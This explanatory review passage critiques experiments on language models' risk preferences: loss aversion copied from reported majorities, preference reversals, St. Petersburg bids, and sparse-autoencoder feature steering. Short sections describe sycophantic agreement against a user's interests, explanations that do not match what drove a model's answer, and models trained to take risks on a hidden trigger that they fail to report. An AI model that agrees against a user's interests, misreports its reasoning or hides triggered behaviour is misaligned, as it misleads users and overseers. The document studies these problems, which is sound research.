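so a Tenit would have to be worth more than 1.67 Tanas. The reported choices show only that people value it at more than about 1.09. For a sure 5 Tenits the condition becomes 5t > 5t + 5, which is impossible.

In the second study, people chose 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas and so revealed no preference. The effect size, measured as Cohen's d (a difference between averages in units of their standard deviation), was 0.72. The paper gives two values for the first study, 0.61 in that study's results and 0.82 in the comparison between the studies. We therefore can't tell whether the uninformative choices in the second study had a slightly larger or slightly smaller effect than the informative choices in the first.

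In GPT-4o's written answers, every agent mistakenly inferred from the choice of 28 Tenits over 26 Tanas that people prefer Tenits. The choices themselves give no reason to think so, but the prompt made the mistake easier. It introduced the choices by saying that people "tend to treat them differently", and then listed only choices of Tenits, so a reader who trusts the introduction has some reason to guess that the difference favours Tenits. The lottery also always named the supposedly preferred currency first, so a model that favours whichever currency comes first would produce the same pattern. A cleaner version of the test would drop the introduction and vary the order.

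### Loss aversion copied from other people

The third study was about loss aversion, which means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. The agents could accept or reject six coin tosses, each of which paid $6 on tails and cost between $2 and $7 on heads. Before choosing, they read about an invented experiment with the same six tosses. In one version, the participants were loss-averse, and 55% refused to risk $4 while 75% refused to risk $6. In the other, they sought gains, and most refused only the toss that risked $7. The prompt gave the number of participants as either 10,583 or 43.

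Yechiam and Tarabeih summarised each agent's answers with λ, the weight of losses relative to gains, where 1 means equal weight. They divided the $6 gain by the largest loss the agent accepted and by the smallest it rejected, then averaged the two results. An agent that would risk $4 but not $5 has a λ of (6/4 + 6/5) / 2 = 1.35.

| Model | Participants in the prompt | λ with 10,583 people | λ with 43 people |
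|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | loss-averse | 1.257 | 1.218 |
| GPT-4o | gain-seeking | 1.072 | 1.072 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | loss-averse | 1.742 | 1.742 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | gain-seeking | 0.940 | 0.929 |

Qwen probably looked up the majority's answer to each lottery and repeated it, which doesn't require any grasp of loss aversion. An agent that copies the loss-averse majority risks $3 but not $4, which gives a λ of 1.75. One that copies the gain-seeking majority risks $6 but not $7, which gives a λ of 0.929. Qwen's averages were within about 0.01 of these values in every condition. GPT-4o moved in the same direction but not as far.

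The number of participants made almost no difference. Yechiam and Tarabeih take this as a failure of statistical reasoning, since 43 people may not represent the population. The criticism is fair for the narrow majorities in the prompt, such as the 55% who refused to risk $4, but too harsh for the wide ones. If people in general were evenly split over risking $6, a majority as large as 75% among 43 people would occur by chance about once in 500 experiments. A better reason to discount the report is that it describes other people, which is true whatever the sample size.

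In the third study, the report influenced GPT-4o most near the model's own point of indifference, which is consistent with tie-breaking. Without any report, GPT-4o was slightly loss-averse (λ = 1.09), so it would be indifferent at a loss of about $5.50. The report swayed it most when the loss was $5, even though rejecting the lottery then gives up 50 cents on average, and less when the loss was $6, where rejecting it costs nothing on average. When GPT-4o answered all six questions together, the report mattered only when gain and loss were equal.

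Newer models leave fewer choices open to this kind of influence. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 chose a gamble over a sure option 99.2% of the time when the gamble had the higher expected value, 2.6% when it had the lower and 27.8% when the two were equal. For GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of the model that Yechiam and Tarabeih tested, the corresponding shares were 82.9%, 53.6% and 56.6%. The small model GPT-5-nano took 14% of the equal-value gambles in one version of the experiment and 44% in another, while its shares for the other gambles changed by less than one percentage point. If a report about other people still sways models like these, it probably does so mainly when the options have equal expected value, but that remains to be tested.

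A model can reasonably treat strangers' preferences as tie-breakers, but it should give the user's own preference more weight than that. For example, a user with a square-root utility should take a sure $500 over an even chance of $1,100 or nothing, although this gives up $50 of expected value. A model that uses her preference only when the expected values are equal will recommend the gamble.

In the fourth study the agents read the abstracts of three real meta-analyses (papers that pool the results of many experiments). One, by Brown and colleagues, puts people's average λ at 1.96. Another, which Yechiam wrote with Zeif, puts it at 1.07 for lotteries with equal gains and losses. After the Brown abstract, λ was 1.785 for GPT-4o and 1.170 for Qwen. After the Yechiam and Zeif abstract, it was about 1.04 for both. The researchers gave the full papers only to GPT-4o, whose λ was 1.519 with the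 Brown paper and 1.082 with the Yechiam and Zeif paper. Yechiam and Tarabeih call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the papers describe loss aversion as a bias and the models adopt it anyway.

The prompt weakens that conclusion. It included an instruction to answer "using *only* the information provided below", and the abstract contained little besides how heavily people weigh losses. An agent that answers as those people did is arguably following the instruction. The third study had no such instruction, so it is better evidence that models copy.

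### Stating the expected payoff

One test is to write out each gamble's expected payoff and see whether the model changes its choice. This adds no new information, since anyone can calculate the expected payoff from the payoffs and probabilities, so a model that had already weighed them should keep its choice. In *More Than Just Style*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this test to compare two trained personalities.

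They used DPO to train two variants of each of four small Llama and Qwen models from 2024, one towards "Thinking" and one towards "Feeling", which are opposite poles in the Myers–Briggs personality questionnaire. Thinking stands for logic and consistency, and Feeling stands for personal values and concern for others. Neither pole is about risk.

After the expected payoffs appeared, the Thinking variant of Llama 3.1 8B changed 82.5% of its choices and the Feeling variant changed 50.0%. The Thinking variant changed more often in all four models, but the difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests in only two, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. The test used just 80 prompts, built from 20 combinations of probability and payoff.

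The percentages count every changed choice, whether or not it was an improvement, so the Thinking variant's response to the mathematics doesn't show that it reasons better. A model that reasoned well from the start would have had nothing to change. By the same measure, the unmodified Llama 3.1 8B changed every one of its choices. Apparently it had not been choosing by expected payoff before, and both kinds of training made it respond less to the added line.

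The Feeling variant's 50.0% is also suspiciously regular, because the variant changed exactly half of its choices in each of the 20 combinations. Each combination appeared with the options in both orders and in two presentation formats, so the variant may have been reacting to the order or the format more than to the odds. However, in the researchers' larger set of gambles, it picked option B 85% of the time, compared with 56% for the unmodified model.

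That larger set contains 1,764 pairs of gambles that differ in how widely their payoffs spread. Liu and colleagues also gave the unmodified models a short prompt asking for a Thinking or a Feeling preference. The table shows how often each model then chose the gamble with the wider spread.

| Model | No personality prompt | Thinking prompt | Feeling prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.5% | 22.9% | 23.0% |
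| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.5% | 29.7% | 41.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 71.2% | 72.8% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.2% | 42.5% | 37.8% |

The two opposite prompts, Thinking and Feeling, moved the choices in the same direction in every model. In Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B, both cut the share of wide spreads by more than 30 percentage points, so the particular personality hardly mattered. Some other feature of the prompts, perhaps the mere presence of an instruction about how to decide, made these models more cautious. An experimenter who had tried only the Thinking prompt would have attributed the caution to the logical personality it described. A user's stated preference about risk could likewise change a model's choices for reasons unrelated to its content.

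### Low bids in the St. Petersburg game

A model may also give a cautious answer without weighing risk. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models with the St. Petersburg game, an eighteenth-century puzzle. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible toss adds $1 to the expected value (half of $2, a quarter of $4, and so on), so the expected value is infinite. Yet people offer only small sums to play.

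Most models did the same. At a temperature of 0.7 (a setting that controls how random the output is), 26 of the 28 made a finite bid, and the median was $10. Such bids can be reasonable. A player with logarithmic utility (r = 1) who has $1,000 should pay up to about $11, and each doubling of her wealth raises that limit by roughly a dollar.

The researchers then stopped the game after 20 tosses, which reduces the expected value to $21. The shortened game can never pay more than the full one, so no one should bid more for it, whatever their attitude to risk. 26 of the 28 models bid the expected value. Since the median bid for the full game was $10, at least 11 models must have bid more for the shortened game than for the full one. They seem to have bid the expected value when it was finite and a conventional small number when it was infinite.

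In another version the player had $10,000 and could play 100 times at a fixed price per game. About half the models (13 or 15, depending on the temperature) bid $100, which would use all the player's money. Her chance of winning it back would then be below 3%, because she would normally need a prize of $8,192 or more. A risk-neutral player should still accept, because the expected value is infinite, but someone as cautious as Holt and Laury's typical participants should refuse.

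Huang and colleagues also varied the player's occupation, from a sorter of farm produce to a nurse to a manager of computer systems. They hoped bids would rise with income, as they would expect from people. Between 22 and 24 of the models, depending on the temperature, gave flat or irregular bids. This is a much smaller fault than paying more for the shortened game. The manager earns about six times as much as the sorter, but for a player with logarithmic utility that would justify bidding only $2 or $3 more. Occupation also reveals little about a person's taste for risk.

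Telling the models to imagine being human had a modest effect. The researchers classified 13 of 112 response patterns as human-like without this instruction and 27 with it, while 65% of the patterns stayed in the same class. The prompts also required answers to be only a number, and the researchers switched off written reasoning in most of the models that offer it. If allowed to reason in writing, a model might work out that the full game is worth at least as much as the short one.

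None of these prompts stated an attitude to risk, so the experiment tests default caution. But even if a user says she is cautious and the model names a small sum, that sum could also be the model's default answer rather than a response to her preference. Changing the game would show which it is.

### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

An expected utility maximiser who prefers one gamble to another must also put a higher price on it, because her lowest selling price for a gamble is its certainty equivalent. In the early 1970s the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often break this rule by choosing a gamble with a high chance of a small prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, but asking for more money to give up the second.

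A preregistered experiment with 25,920 calls tested Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5 for the same reversal. It used 28 pairs of gambles with similar expected values. For each pair, the model chose between the gambles in one call and gave a selling price for each gamble in two separate calls. The experiment repeated every question ten times, in three formats, at each model's lowest and highest reasoning setting.

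Suppose a model chooses the safer bet with frequency p, and prices it higher than the long shot with frequency q. The rate of inconsistency is then

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

The first term covers cases where the model chooses the safer bet but prices the long shot higher, and the second covers cases where it chooses the long shot but prices the safer bet higher. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.35, the rate is 0.52 + 0.07 = 0.59.

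In the main format, choices and prices conflicted 48.4% of the time on average at the lowest reasoning settings. Random answers would also conflict half the time, but should do so equally in both directions. In the models' answers, the familiar pattern of choosing the safer bet while pricing the long shot higher accounted for 38.9 percentage points, and the reverse for only 9.5. At the highest settings, the total fell to 30.7%, with 25.4 points still from the familiar pattern. Choices and prices rarely conflicted when one gamble dominated the other, so the models could compare gambles when the comparison was easy.

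The cause is uncertain. Asking for a choice may draw attention to the probabilities, while asking for a price draws attention to the money. The models may also have learned the pattern from published accounts of Lichtenstein and Slovic's famous experiments.

For a user, the reversal means that a model's apparent risk attitude depends on how she asks. Expected utility theory allows no risk attitude that implies both answers, so at least one of them doesn't fit her preference. If an assistant recommends one investment when she asks it to choose but values another more highly when she asks for prices, she may not notice the conflict, because each answer looks sensible alone. These prompts stated no preference. Adding "I am cautious" and checking whether the prices change as well as the choices would be a good test of whether a model has understood the statement, since words such as "safe" suggest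 an option more readily than an amount of money.

### Stated principles and named options

Models also don't always follow principles they endorse themselves. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash general questions about how to decide, each worded 11 ways, and then gave them specific cases. A model that endorsed a principle in 9 of 11 wordings but followed it in 5 of 10 cases would have a deviation of 0.818 − 0.5 = 0.318. The researchers had to leave out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it gave neutral answers to about 84% of the general questions.

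On the six questions about risk, the average deviation was 0.466 for GPT-4.1 and 0.260 for Gemini. On one of these questions, GPT-4.1's deviation was 1, the largest possible, so it always endorsed one principle and never followed it.

A deviation of 1 is hard to defend, but a moderate one may be reasonable. The researchers deliberately varied features such as the probabilities from case to case, and a risk-averse person will still gamble when the odds are good enough. Someone who endorses caution in all 11 wordings and gambles in four cases out of ten would get a deviation of 0.4, whether or not those four gambles were worth taking. A choice contradicts the principle only if it conflicts with what the principle implies for that case. Gu and colleagues also claim that context changes GPT-4.1's internal reasoning more deeply than Gemini's, because a second statistic differs more between the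 two. Both statistics come from the models' short answers, so neither can show anything about internal reasoning.

One pair of their cases resembles a common situation, in which the prompt names the gamble to pick. In both versions, the model chooses between $50 for certain and a 50% chance of $100, but the second adds that most players have recently chosen the gamble. Like the third study with coin tosses, this tests whether a model follows other people. If the user names the gamble herself, the model's choice may reflect sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with a user when they should not.

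Sycophancy is difficult to identify here, because a user who asks for the gamble has given some evidence about what suits her. If she wants the 50% chance of $100, a model that agrees may be respecting her taste, since the options have equal expected values. Agreement is clearly a fault only when no plausible taste supports the choice. For instance, a user might ask for a 50% chance of $1,100 when a 50% chance of $1,200 is also available. A model that agrees without mentioning the better gamble is following her stated preference against her interests.

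## Measurements of what the instruction changes inside the model

A sycophantic model and one that has weighed the user's preference can give the same answer, so researchers often can't distinguish them from choices alone. If researchers can read a model's internal numbers, they can also look for the concepts that an instruction such as "be more risk-averse" activates, or leave the prompt unchanged and change the numbers directly while the model runs, which is called activation steering. Both methods require access to the model's internals, so these experiments use small open models. The experiments also assign the preference to the model rather than test one reported by a user.

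### How a sparse autoencoder works

In the November 2026 version of *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, Hui Chen, Antoine Didisheim and colleagues study Gemma-2-9B, an open model that Google released in 2024. Like other language models, Gemma splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it keeps a list of 3,584 numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer adds a correction to this list. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for each possible next token. The individual numbers have no clear meaning, because the model represents far more concepts than it has numbers and spreads each concept over many of them.

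A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the list in a more readable form. Its first half, the encoder, turns the 3,584 numbers into 131,072 new ones, called features, most of which are zero for any given text. Its second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original list from the features. Training minimises

‖r − r̂‖² + λ × (number of non-zero features)

where r is the original list and r̂ is the rebuilt one. The first term penalises lost information, the second penalises the use of many features, and λ sets the balance between them. Under this pressure, single features tend to specialise in single concepts. The language model itself doesn't change. Chen and colleagues used an autoencoder that Google DeepMind had already trained.

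The decoder also makes steering possible. It has a fixed direction for each feature, a list of 3,584 numbers that it adds in proportion to the feature's value. To steer the model towards a feature, researchers multiply its direction d by a strength α and add the result to the residual stream:

r_steered = r + αd

The remaining layers then run as usual.

### How the features got their labels

The features come without names, so Chen and colleagues labeled them using 46 economic topics chosen in advance, including Risk Aversion, Hedging and Capital Budgeting. They had a GPT model write short phrases that a financial journalist might use about each topic, ran the phrases through Gemma, and recorded each feature's average value for each topic. They then labeled each feature with the topic to which it responded both strongly and selectively.

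Suppose a feature averages 6 on the Risk Aversion phrases, 4 on the Hedging phrases and 0 on everything else. Its mean over all 46 topics is 0.22, so it exceeds the mean by 5.78 for Risk Aversion and 3.78 for Hedging, or about 60% and 40% of the combined excess. Multiplying each share by the feature's average for that topic gives scores of 3.6 and 1.6, so the feature is labeled Risk Aversion. The researchers then dropped features that responded to too many topics, along with the weakest features in each topic, which left 7,278 features, or 5.6% of the total.

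These labels are fairly loose inferences. The feature in the example counts as a Risk Aversion feature although it responds two-thirds as strongly to hedging, and the cut-off admits features spread over the equivalent of about ten topics. Also, because the phrases are about risk aversion, a feature that responds to them may represent the subject rather than a risk-averse attitude.

The researchers checked the features by steering the model towards each topic while asking it to name three financial or economic concepts. Steering towards Derivatives produced words such as "option" and "straddle", and the other topics mostly produced suitable words too, which confirms that the features are connected to the right vocabulary. To find out whether the Risk Aversion feature represents an attitude, we have to look at its effect on choices.

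### A risk-averse prompt and a risk-aversion feature

In the main experiment, Gemma chose between a fund that tracks the S&P 500 stock index and US Treasury bonds. A second version offered a technology start-up and a municipal bond fund. The researchers recorded the probability the model gave each answer to measure how strongly it favored one option. They then tried to make it more cautious by telling it to be more risk-averse or by strengthening a Risk Aversion feature.

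The prompt and feature steering both increased the activation of the Risk Aversion topic. The prompt also changed the activation of many other topics, some by about as much, while feature steering had much smaller side effects. Chen and colleagues conclude that a prompt can't isolate a preference, so an experimenter can't attribute a changed choice to the preference alone.

The side effects are weaker evidence than they look. They are changes in feature activation, summed within each topic, and the researchers note elsewhere in the paper that activation doesn't establish an effect on the answer. Some of the difference between the methods also comes from their design, because a prompt adds a sentence that the model has to process, whereas feature steering adds the direction of a single feature. A cautious investor also has good reason to consider some of the 46 topics, such as Hedging and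 Value at Risk.

Choices jumped when prompts raised the requested risk aversion in small increments, such as "1%", "2%" or "3% more risk-averse". The paper plots the resulting probabilities but doesn't give the numbers. The jumps remained when the requests ranged in small steps from 10% less to 10% more risk-averse, and they appeared in GPT-5.5's choices for both pairs of investments.

A sudden change in choice can be correct, since the better of two gambles switches at a single value of r. These prompts give no payoffs or probabilities, so nobody can calculate where the switch should happen. But a tiny increase in caution should change the choice only if the model was almost indifferent beforehand. Two very different models are unlikely to both be almost indifferent between both pairs of investments, so they are probably responding to the words "more risk-averse" and largely ignoring the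 number.

Feature steering changed the probability gradually, but the researchers had designed the strength scale to produce this. A strength of 50% is meant to move the probability halfway from its starting value to certainty. If the model starts with a 40% probability of choosing the Treasuries, the target is 70%, and the researchers estimate the α that would reach it. A more informative result is that strengths calibrated on one prompt had nearly the same effect on two reworded versions of it. By contrast, the same verbal instruction had a small, abrupt or negligible effect depending on the setting.

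In a related experiment, the researchers used each method to make Gemma more or less optimistic and had it classify news alerts about companies as positive or negative. The table gives the exact share of alerts it classified as positive. The strengths are not comparable between the two columns.

| Strength | Feature steering | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | 58.4% | 0.0% |
| −50 | 61.6% | 0.2% |
| −30 | 64.2% | 0.1% |
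| 0 | 67.6% | 67.6% |
| 30 | 70.2% | 84.8% |
| 50 | 72.0% | 83.2% |
| 100 | 77.4% | 92.6% |

The jump is a mistake here, because someone who becomes less optimistic doesn't start to see all company news as bad. Prompting also removed useful information from the classifications. The researchers simulated a trading strategy that bought shares after positive classifications and bet against them after negative ones. Its Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, was 4.24 without steering. It fell to 0.28 and 1.67 with the two most extreme prompts, while steering the feature downwards raised it to 4.51.

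### The dominated project

The clearest failure was in Gemma's choice between two projects with identical risk but different net present values. A project's net present value is what its future cash flows are worth today, minus its cost. Since the risk is the same, the project with the higher value dominates the other.

The researchers again made the model more risk-averse, both by feature steering and by prompting. With feature steering, it chose the better project at every strength they tried. When prompted, it switched from the better project to the worse one once the request for risk aversion became strong enough. Chen and colleagues found the same general pattern with other prompts and decisions.

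The activation of the Capital Budgeting topic also fell when the choice reversed. When the researchers tested the topic labels, this topic's features made the model produce terms such as "NPV", so a plausible explanation is that the instruction drew the model away from the relevant calculation. But this is only a correlation, and the model may instead have associated caution with modest returns, as is often right for investments, and picked the project with the smaller number. Raising the Capital Budgeting features while keeping the cautious prompt would test whether the fall in activation caused the reversal.

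This result is stronger evidence against the prompt than the side effects or the jumps, because it doesn't depend on the feature labels or on a guess about how cautious the model should be.

It is less clear why feature steering passed this test. The researchers used steering strengths that they had calibrated to change a choice in another prompt, so it didn't pass simply because the steering was too weak. The feature may represent a real attitude to risk, which should not affect a choice between equally risky projects. But it might instead favour whichever option the prompt describes as low-risk, and neither project in this test fits that description better than the other. The choice between a sure $250 and a 50% chance of $1,100 could distinguish these explanations, since a moderately cautious chooser should still gamble there.

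The researchers ran GPT-5.5 only on the two investment choices, not on the dominated-project test, so the reversal has been shown in only one model, which dates from 2024 and has nine billion parameters. Newer models may not show it. When one gamble dominated the other, leading models' choices rarely conflicted with the prices they gave, although those prompts stated no preference. The behavioural half of the test needs no access to a model's internals, so anyone could run it on a current model.

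### Steering vectors from choices between gambles

Chen and colleagues used phrases about risk to find their feature in Gemma-2-9B. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) used the same model but started from choices between gambles that could pay $0, $50 or $100 with varying probabilities.

In each round the model chose between two gambles. The researchers kept the gamble it chose, replaced the other with a random new one and asked again, for 3,000 rounds in all. The prompt never mentioned earlier choices. Gambles that the model favours survive for longer under this procedure, which is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods for sampling from an unknown distribution. Suppose that the model chooses gamble X over gamble Y with probability

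P(X over Y) = π(X) / (π(X) + π(Y))

where π measures how strongly it favours each gamble. In the long run, gambles then appear in proportion to their π. If X beats Y 75% of the time, X has three times the π of Y, and gambles like X turn up three times as often.

The researchers then asked the model how much each gamble appealed to it and recorded the residual stream while the model processed the question. They fitted a regression to predict π from these activations and used the regression weights as the steering vector. For comparison, they made a second vector in the same way from the highest price the model would pay for each gamble. A third vector, made without gambles, was the average difference between the model's activations for words such as "danger" and "gamble" and those for words such as "safety" and "caution".

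Zhu and colleagues tested the vectors on four choices. One was between an 80% chance of winning $4,000 and a sure $3,000, and another was between a 5% chance of winning $100 and a sure $5. The other two used the same amounts as losses. The model chose the risky option more often when the researchers added either vector based on gambles, and less often when they subtracted it. The vector based on words had little effect. This is modest evidence against the simplest account of word-matching, in which any push towards the idea of safety would produce the safe choice, though a difference between isolated words is a crude measure of that idea.

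The four choices test the direction of the effect but not its size. Under constant relative risk aversion, the sure $3,000 is better for anyone whose coefficient of risk aversion, r, is above about 0.22, and the sure $5 is better for anyone whose r is above 0. Reasonable people could choose either option in both cases, so almost any shift looks acceptable.

The vector may also represent something other than risk attitude. Moving probability from the $0 payoff to the $100 payoff makes a gamble better for everyone, whatever their risk attitude, so π must partly measure how good a gamble is. Adding a vector for "this gamble is attractive" would increase risk-taking in all four test choices, but it could also make the model accept gambles that even a risk-seeker should reject. A simple check would be to offer the model, with the vector added, a choice between a 5% chance of $100 and a sure $100.

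The vectors also had effects beyond gambles. Steering with them changed the model's riskiness ratings for 150 real activities, such as bungee jumping and betting on horses, and how it completed sentences about them. Gemma called stealing an extra cable connection "a slightly more minor offense" than some other thefts when steered towards risk with the MCMC vector, and "not ethical" when steered towards caution.

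Zhu and colleagues treat these effects as a success because the altered preference transfers to distant tasks, but they are a defect in an assistant that should follow a user's risk attitude. A cautious person accepts less risk than a bold one, but both can agree on how dangerous bungee jumping is and on whether theft is wrong. If steering also changes the model's estimate of danger, the assistant will give cautious and bold users different information about the same activity.

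The results don't suggest a single internal direction for risk preference. The MCMC vector and the price vector should capture the same preference, yet their correlation was −0.63 in the first layer and 0.04 in the tenth, and it reached 0.64 only near the output. The MCMC vector also affected choices most in layer 39 but ratings most in layer 8. For risk ratings, the word-based vector did better than the price vector under cautious steering, and in the smaller Gemma-2-2B it did better in both steering directions. These results contradict the paper's conclusion that both gamble-based vectors consistently beat the word-based one. Gemma-2-2B always chose the risky option in the four test choices, and none of the vectors noticeably changed this.

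### Whether models' explanations match what drives their answers

Users can ask a model why it recommended an option, but they can't inspect its residual stream. Chen and colleagues had Gemma read newspaper articles and predict whether each would raise or lower economic quantities such as employment or consumer prices. They then compared its explanations with the features that contributed to its answers.

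The researchers measured a feature's contribution by multiplying its value by the rate at which small changes in it shift the log-odds of predicting a rise. A feature with a value of 2 and a rate of 0.3 contributes 0.6, which multiplies the odds of predicting a rise by about 1.8. The contributions differed greatly from the model's stated reasons, and the researchers concluded that the model's explanations do not reliably describe its reasoning.

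The model also made a wrong forecast for the 2008 financial crisis. It predicted a rise in the interest rate on three-month Treasury bills, while professional forecasters predicted a fall. Its explanation was that investors were fleeing to safety, but such investors buy Treasury bills, which pushes the rate down, so the explanation supports the opposite forecast. When the researchers raised the feature most closely associated with Quantitative Easing (large-scale bond purchases by a central bank), the model predicted a fall and cited the central bank's response. The explanation changed along with the internal cause, so explanations may carry some information even when they are unreliable.

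The contributions are approximations that depend on the inferred labels and a small share of the features, so the method could miss a reason that affected the answer. *Sparse Reasoning Chains* reports a similar result for risk assessments based on companies' earnings calls. Its explanations, which a language model writes from the concepts that sparse autoencoders detect, were more faithful than the models' own. It also relies on sparse autoencoders, so it is not a fully independent check.

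Other evidence comes from comparing a model's beliefs with its choices. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng finds a gap between the two in financial advice and attributes it to the positive or negative tone of the content that the model retrieves. Fine-tuning on positive or negative text changed how much risk the models took, even when the text had nothing to do with finance. A model could therefore describe the odds correctly to a user and still recommend a gamble for an unrelated reason. A reasoning model's written thinking may not show why it recommended a gamble, because the thinking and the final answer can differ in how faithfully they reflect what influenced the model. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines this difference.

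Models can describe their own risk attitude correctly in at least one setting. *Interim Research Report: Mechanisms of Awareness* trained copies of Gemma 3 12B on 288 short questions, each with a safe and a risky option. One question offered a choice between a meme that would certainly get 100 likes and a meme that would get either 1,000 or none. One copy learned to choose the safe options and another the risky ones. When asked about its risk tolerance, each copy gave a description that matched the choices it had learned, although the training had included no self-descriptions.

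The researchers found that training a small addition to a single layer was enough to produce the behaviour, and that this in effect added the same steering vector to nearly every token. The vector for safety pointed weakly towards words such as "cautious" and "reduction" and away from "thrilling". It affected choices and self-descriptions in roughly the same layers, and removing the word "you" from the questions made little difference. The model may therefore have no separate ability to observe its own preferences. A push towards caution could produce both the safe choice and the claim to be cautious, in which case a user would learn little from the claim beyond what the choices already show.

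The models also failed to describe a more complicated preference accurately. The researchers trained some copies to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. These copies learned the behaviour, but they were no more likely than the original model to report having a trigger. An earlier study had found some awareness of triggers in GPT-4o, and the researchers suspect that the earlier result was luck or that Gemma 3 is too small to show the same awareness. On this evidence, a model can correctly describe itself as generally cautious but be wrong about when it takes risks.

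## Experiments with preferences written by real people

In most experiments so far, researchers wrote the preferences they gave the model. A real user has to describe her own attitude to risk, and she may leave out something important or state a rule she doesn't follow. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, the economists Keaton Ellis and Wanying Huang tested how well a model can act on such descriptions, and whether it does better with a record of the person's choices.

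### The lottery experiment

Ellis and Huang recruited American adults online between February and April 2026. Participants first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, with each lottery's average payment, variability, and best and worst outcomes on the screen. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. They had to spend at least a minute writing and could look back at their earlier choices. Afterward, they chose from 13 new pairs themselves. Of the 296 people who finished, Ellis and Huang excluded six whose instructions were useless (one wrote only "select A") and 23 who had pasted in text, which left 267. Each bonus payment came from a single lottery that either the participant or an agent had chosen, so people had a reason to write useful instructions.

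Claude Opus 4.5 then predicted each person's 13 new choices. One agent saw only that person's instructions, and another saw only their 13 earlier choices. The match rate is the share of new choices that an agent predicted correctly. Participants didn't know that the predictions would be judged against their new choices, so they had no reason to make those choices fit their instructions.

Each set of 13 pairs had two easy questions, five hard ones and six that the paper calls behavioural. In an easy question, one lottery dominates the other or has a much higher expected value. In a hard question, the expected values are usually close, the lotteries tend to have more possible outcomes, and no simple rule gives the answer. The behavioural questions look for choices that expected utility theory doesn't allow. With prizes of $30 and $40 for illustration, two of them would be:

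- $30 for certain, or an 80% chance of $40.
- A 25% chance of $30, or a 20% chance of $40.

Each chance of winning in the second pair is a quarter of the corresponding chance in the first. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, someone should take the sure $30 when u(30) > 0.8 × u(40). Multiplying both sides by 0.25 gives 0.25 × u(30) > 0.2 × u(40), so she should also prefer the 25% chance of $30. Many people instead take the sure $30 in the first pair and the 20% chance of $40 in the second, which economists call the common ratio effect. "I am cautious" describes such a person poorly, since she chooses the safer option in the first pair and the riskier one in the second.

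### What the instructions added

| What the prediction was based on | Match rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's own instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from her 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |
| A standard risk-aversion model fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

The person's own instructions raised the match rate by about six percentage points, which is less than one extra correct prediction in 13. Two of the person's earlier choices raised it by as much, if they came from the hard or the behavioural questions. All 13 choices added another three points, a small but statistically significant improvement.

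The last row of the table comes from a conventional economic model, with no language model involved. For each participant, Ellis and Huang estimated a coefficient of constant relative risk aversion and an amount of random error, then used them to predict the new choices. The difference between this model's 75% and Claude's 74% was not statistically significant, and the two made the same prediction 80% of the time. Claude therefore seems to have used the choice data about as well as a simple economic model can.

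Six points may be a larger share of the possible improvement than it appears. People often choose differently when they face the same lotteries twice, so even a perfect description of someone would not predict all of her choices. If no agent could exceed 80%, the instructions would have added six of the 15 available points. Their improvement was also two-thirds as large as the improvement from all 13 choices.

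The experiment favoured past choices because the new lotteries resembled the old ones, so an agent could sometimes predict well by repeating an earlier answer. Two of the new questions were old ones with the stakes multiplied by ten. This similarity can't fully explain the advantage of past choices, which was about the same for the behavioural questions (70% against 66%), where the probabilities had changed considerably. But people who ask a chatbot about a pension rarely have a record of near-identical decisions to give it.

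Instructions also led to more errors on the easy questions, where the match rate was 95% compared with 99% for past choices. This may be because Claude sometimes applied a rule such as "take the safer option" even when the other lottery was clearly better.

### Why the instructions fell short

People's instructions might do worse because a risk attitude is hard to put into words, or because people describe theirs badly. To test this, Ellis and Huang had Claude write the instructions. Claude saw a participant's 13 choices and the information and directions she had received, then described her preferences for another agent to follow. These descriptions reached 73%, significantly better than people's own instructions and statistically indistinguishable from giving the agent the choices themselves. Much of the loss therefore came from what people wrote.

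Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, while people's averaged 239. People used words such as "highest" and "chance" about five times as often as Claude did, while Claude used "expected" and "value" about seven times as often as people did. A participant who writes that she wants the highest chance of winning does not say how much money she would give up to get it.

How well the instructions are written seems to matter more than which model reads them. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, it reached only 71% with the instructions it wrote itself, which did no better than people's, and 74% with Claude's.

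Claude's descriptions put participants' past choices into words, so these results don't show that participants knew their preferences but couldn't express them. A participant may have written a vague instruction because she had never worked out how much money she would give up for safety. She could still benefit from a model that drafts a description from a few of her choices and lets her correct it, though the experiment didn't test this.

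Ellis and Huang's second piece of evidence is much weaker. They measured how similar in meaning each person's instructions were to Claude's version. In their regression, the fitted gap between the two agents falls from 16 points at a similarity of zero to about 8 at a similarity of one. About half the gap therefore remains, although they report that greater similarity essentially closes it. The relationship is significant only at the 10% level, and similarity explains just over 1% of the variation in the gap.

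### Differences in people's ability to instruct agents

Skill at writing instructions can matter even when the goal is clear. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra had participants write instructions for agents that negotiated the price of a used Toyota Camry. Without a deal, the seller would trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer would pay a dealer $22,000, so the two sides were bargaining over $4,000. Participants all wrote instructions for both roles and had the same goal, because their bonus rose with the share of the $4,000 that their agents won. They could test their instructions in simulated negotiations as often as they liked.

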